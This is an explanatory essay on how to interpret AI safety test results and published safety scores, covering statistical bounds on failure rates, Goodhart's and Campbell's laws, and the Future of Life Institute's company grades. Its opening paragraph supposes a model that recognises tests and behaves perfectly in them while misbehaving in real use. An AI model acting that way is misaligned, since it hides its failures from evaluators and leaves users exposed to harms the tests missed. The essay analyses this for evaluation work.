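The rule of three could become almost useless if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 real conversations, but recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers who run 30,000 tests have a 74% chance of seeing no failures, and would then report an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. Only the 300 tests that the model did not recognise were informative, and those support a bound of 1%.

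### When a modest bound is enough

These limits also affect safety profiles and estimates of expected loss. A safety profile needs a failure rate for every row, and each row has fewer tests than a composite has in total. An estimate of expected loss needs the same rates to multiply by severity. But a single figure makes the limits easier to forget, because a score of 99.9 looks the same whether it is based on 1,000 tests or a million. A publisher can correct that by printing the number of tests and the bound with the score.

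Whether a bound is low enough depends on the harm. The tax office in the sample report wanted a leak rate of at most 0.5%, and 600 conversations without a leak would be enough to show that. If an office's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a year and passes all 3,489 tests, the office should expect at most about nine failures a year. If each failure costs $100 to fix, the expected annual loss is at most $860, and further testing may not be worth the money. If each costs $1 million, the limit rises to $8.6 million, and the same test result is not very reassuring.

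Tests are also much better at showing that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 300 tests. A buyer can therefore reject it quickly, even though she could never show that its rival fails less than once in a billion uses. Tests can also set bounds on things other than failure rates. FAR.AI failed to find a general bypass for two models, which set a lower limit on the resources an attacker would need.

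For the gravest harms, developers can try to combine the bounds for separate safeguards. Suppose testers send 3,000 dangerous requests to a model and 3,000 harmful answers to a separate filter, and neither fails once. The upper bound on each one's failure rate is then 1 in 1,000. If the two fail independently, a harmful answer gets past both at most once in a million requests, and testers can reach that bound with 6,000 tests instead of three million. But if they share a weakness, as the two cooling systems with one power supply did, the combined failure rate could still be 1 in 1,000. To establish the one-in-a-million bound without assuming independence, the testers would have to run the two together about three million times.

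## What a published figure does to those it rates

Once a safety score is public, developers have a reason to raise it. Defenders of public scores expect developers to do so by making their systems safer, since customers and governments can see who scored lowest. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom the Future of Life Institute quotes in support of its index, says that such evaluations can "encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches". Critics expect developers to find easier ways to raise their scores.

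### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Under Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, the target also distorts the activity being measured. His 1976 example was school tests, which are useful under ordinary teaching. But if teachers aim at the scores, the scores become less informative and the teaching gets worse.

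A developer can raise a model's safety score by training it on the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model fails on 5% of a benchmark's public prompts and 5% of new prompts about the same hazards. After training on the public prompts, it fails on 0.5% of those but still on 4.5% of the new ones. A tester who writes new prompts will notice the gap. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new school mathematics problems to check for such a gap. Several families of models did worse on the new problems than on the public ones, though the leading models showed little sign of this.

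A developer can also improve its figure by working only on what the publisher measures. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index covers weapons but not sycophancy, so a developer could move staff from reducing sycophancy to reducing failures on weapons prompts. If those failures then fell from 4% to 2%, testing with new weapons prompts would confirm the improvement, because it would be real. Only a separate test for sycophancy would show that it had got worse.

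A developer can also raise its published score without changing the system, by choosing which result to publish. If a system's scores average 90 with a standard deviation of 2 points between runs, the best of ten runs will average about 93. Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. Arena disputed parts of the study. Its ranking also measures popularity rather than safety.

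I know of no equally direct evidence for safety scores. Kaiyom and colleagues found that most results on common safety benchmarks were missing, but a developer that publishes no result for a benchmark may never have run it.

### How the Future of Life Institute grades companies

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is a good case for studying these effects because its stated purpose is to change what companies do. It grades nine companies, rather than their systems, on 37 indicators in six domains. The table shows two companies' grades in the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions.

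| Domain (indicators in 2026) | Examples of what it covers | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | Tests for dangerous abilities, outside testing | B to C+ | D to D+ |
| Current harms (9) | Benchmark scores, privacy, incidents | C+ to B- | D+ to D- |
| Safety frameworks (4) | Thresholds, oversight | C+ to B- | D+ to C- |
| Existential safety (4) | Plans for controlling future AI | D to D+ | F to F |
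| Governance and accountability (4) | Legal structure, whistleblowing | B- to B | D to D+ |
| Information sharing (10) | Published system prompts, incident reports | A- to B+ | D- to D+ |

For the 2026 edition, seven experts in AI research and governance read public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. It keeps the individual grades confidential.

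The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, that it can't independently verify their claims, and that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice.

Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmark scores, so a company can raise its score a lot without changing any model. With the Winter 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute published advice on how companies could improve their future scores "with relatively modest effort". It told several of them to publish a whistleblower policy and complete the survey.

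Completing the survey is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If reviewers weighted the ten equally, going from an F to an A on the survey would add 4 / (10 × 6), or about 0.07, to the overall score. Companies also score higher on another indicator if they endorse the institute's own statement against building superintelligence.

These steps can still be worthwhile. A whistleblower policy may help an employee report a danger that nobody else has noticed. But the reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta, for example, had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. The index has a separate indicator for a company's record, so a good policy alone does not earn full marks.

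### Three editions compared

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
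| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

Seven of the eight companies scored lower in July 2026 than in December 2025, but six of the seven companies in the July 2025 edition had higher scores a year later. Whether the industry seems to be improving therefore depends on which earlier edition is used for comparison.

Meta's scores rose in four domains that depend largely on what a company publishes and how it organises itself. Its score fell in current harms, where reviewers mentioned a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Critics would predict this pattern, although the institute had just added indicators for incidents and military use to the current harms domain, which may explain part of the fall. Meta also climbed from sixth place to fourth, but it would have come fourth even if its overall score had stayed at 1.10.

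Anthropic's overall score barely moved, although the reviewers thought an important commitment had weakened. The four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain dangers. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks still rose, apparently because its new framework was more detailed and provided for outside reviews. Someone who followed only the grades would have thought Anthropic's commitments had strengthened.

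The retreat is evidence that reputational pressure was too weak to hold companies to the promises that were hardest to keep. The pressure may still have had some effect, since the companies might have retreated further without it.

### Why the scores can't settle the argument

Some of the changes in score probably come from changes in the assessment. Two reviewers left after December and one joined. Suppose eight reviewers gave a company an average of 2.31, and one gave it 3.0. If that reviewer left and nobody else changed their score, the average would fall to 2.21, a bigger drop than OpenAI's.

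DeepSeek's score nearly tripled and then fell by more than half within a year, which seems too erratic to reflect its safety practices alone. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute began giving reviewers an explanation of how Chinese regulation affects companies, which may have raised DeepSeek's score. But the institute kept the explanation in 2026, so it can't account for the fall.

The same edition replaced two robustness tests. In the institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) attributes lower scores for current harms largely to incidents involving ChatGPT, but the new tests could also have lowered them.

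Even with identical indicators and reviewers, there would be no comparison group of similar ungraded companies, because the institute grades nearly all the leading developers. New laws also arrived at the same time, and the institute notes that companies updated their safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

Heart bypass surgery allows a better comparison, because New York and Pennsylvania published death rates from it while other states did not. David Dranove and colleagues compared elderly heart patients across the two groups and concluded in 2003 that, after publication, surgeons operated on healthier patients and outcomes worsened for sicker ones. A surgeon can lower a death rate by refusing the riskiest operations, so a published rate can improve while patients suffer. The study covered only the first few years, but it supports Campbell's fear that publishing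 a measure distorts the activity being measured.

A publisher of AI scores could grade some indicators privately for a year and check whether companies improved more on the published ones.

### Has a score changed a system?

Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" and that more than half of the companies had taken part. But the share that answered fell between December and July. Five companies answered each time, with Meta joining and xAI dropping out, while the number graded rose from eight to nine.

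Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group's latest report card* (2025) reports that Tegmark cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress. Tegmark heads the organisation that publishes the index, and his claim concerns disclosure rather than a change to an AI system.

Companies have also done some of what the reviewers suggested, though the index may have made little difference. Tegan Maharaj, one of the reviewers, told TIME that Zhipu (now Z.ai), xAI and Meta could adopt existing guidelines for assessing risk. Meta and xAI have since published safety frameworks, but both had already promised to do so at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

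OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own tests. The case shows that test results can change what a developer does, but it is not evidence that publishing a score has the same effect.

### Small changes near a line

OpenAI lost 0.03 points between December and July and dropped from a C+ to a C. Google DeepMind lost 0.07 points but kept its C because it stayed 0.01 above the cutoff for a C. Five of the nine companies in the 2026 edition were within 0.05 points of a grade boundary. The institute's full report lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

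A few reviewers' choices can decide such cases. Suppose, for illustration, that five reviewers had graded each domain. OpenAI's score would have been the average of 30 grades, and raising two of them by one step, say from C to C+, would have restored its overall C+.

A published figure matters more to developers when they must meet a threshold to release a system. Suppose a regulator permits release if a system fails on at most 1% of 1,000 prompts. A developer that cuts its failure rate from 5% to 1.5% will almost certainly have made its system much safer, but the regulator will probably still refuse release. One that goes from 1.1% to 0.9% has a better chance of approval, although its system has hardly changed. Developers near the threshold therefore have a strong incentive to make small improvements, while those far above it may have little reason to try.

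Developers also have an incentive to repeat the test. A system with a true failure rate of 1.2% has about a 35% chance of passing by luck. If the developer can run five independent tests and submit the best result, that chance rises to about 88%. A regulator can prevent this by requiring developers to register every official test in advance and report all the results. It can also examine systems that score close to the pass threshold more closely, as American nuclear regulators do with borderline cases.

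### What the remedies cost

Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private because this makes it harder to train on them. But it also prevents outsiders from checking them. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a supposedly harmful prompt asked for tips on dating apps only because they could read it. Private items can also leak, because a developer may keep a record of the prompts when testers use its service.

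New prompts for each edition solve that problem but make it harder to compare scores over time. If a system fails on 4% of last year's prompts and its successor fails on 3% of this year's, the new prompts may be easier. A publisher can check this by running an unchanged open-weight model on both sets. If that model fails on 4% of the old prompts and 6% of the new ones, the new prompts are about one and a half times as hard, so a 3% failure rate on them corresponds to roughly 2% on the old set. This assumes that the new prompts are harder for every system by the same factor, which may not be true.

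Older and newer models can't be compared on a test that nobody can repeat. The Future of Life Institute dropped results from the UK's AI Security Institute and Cisco because it could not replicate their tests on newer models.

A compromise is to keep half of the prompts and replace the other half in each edition. If a system improves only on the old half, its developer may have trained it on those prompts. But each half has a margin of error about 40% wider than the full set's, because it has fewer prompts.

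None of this stops developers from improving only what the publisher measures. To prevent that, the publisher has to test more hazards, perhaps including some it doesn't announce beforehand. A newly added hazard has no earlier results, so the publisher should report it separately until it has results from two editions to compare.

A publisher may also go easy on companies that pay it, a problem that independent funding addresses. Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, but it also sells evaluations to AI developers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card", and its *Latest News* lists Anthropic and OpenAI among the users of its platform. A developer that dislikes its results could switch to another evaluator.

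A publisher that doesn't depend on developers can still have strong views about them. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for AI regulation, and Axios notes that several of the institute's reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release open-weight models. The complaint has some basis, since the institute had earlier advised Meta to be more cautious about releasing weights. But Mistral also lost marks for not publishing a safety framework, which a company can do even if it releases its models' weights.

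Independent funding need not cost any comparability, provided that the new funder leaves the tests and the reviewers alone.
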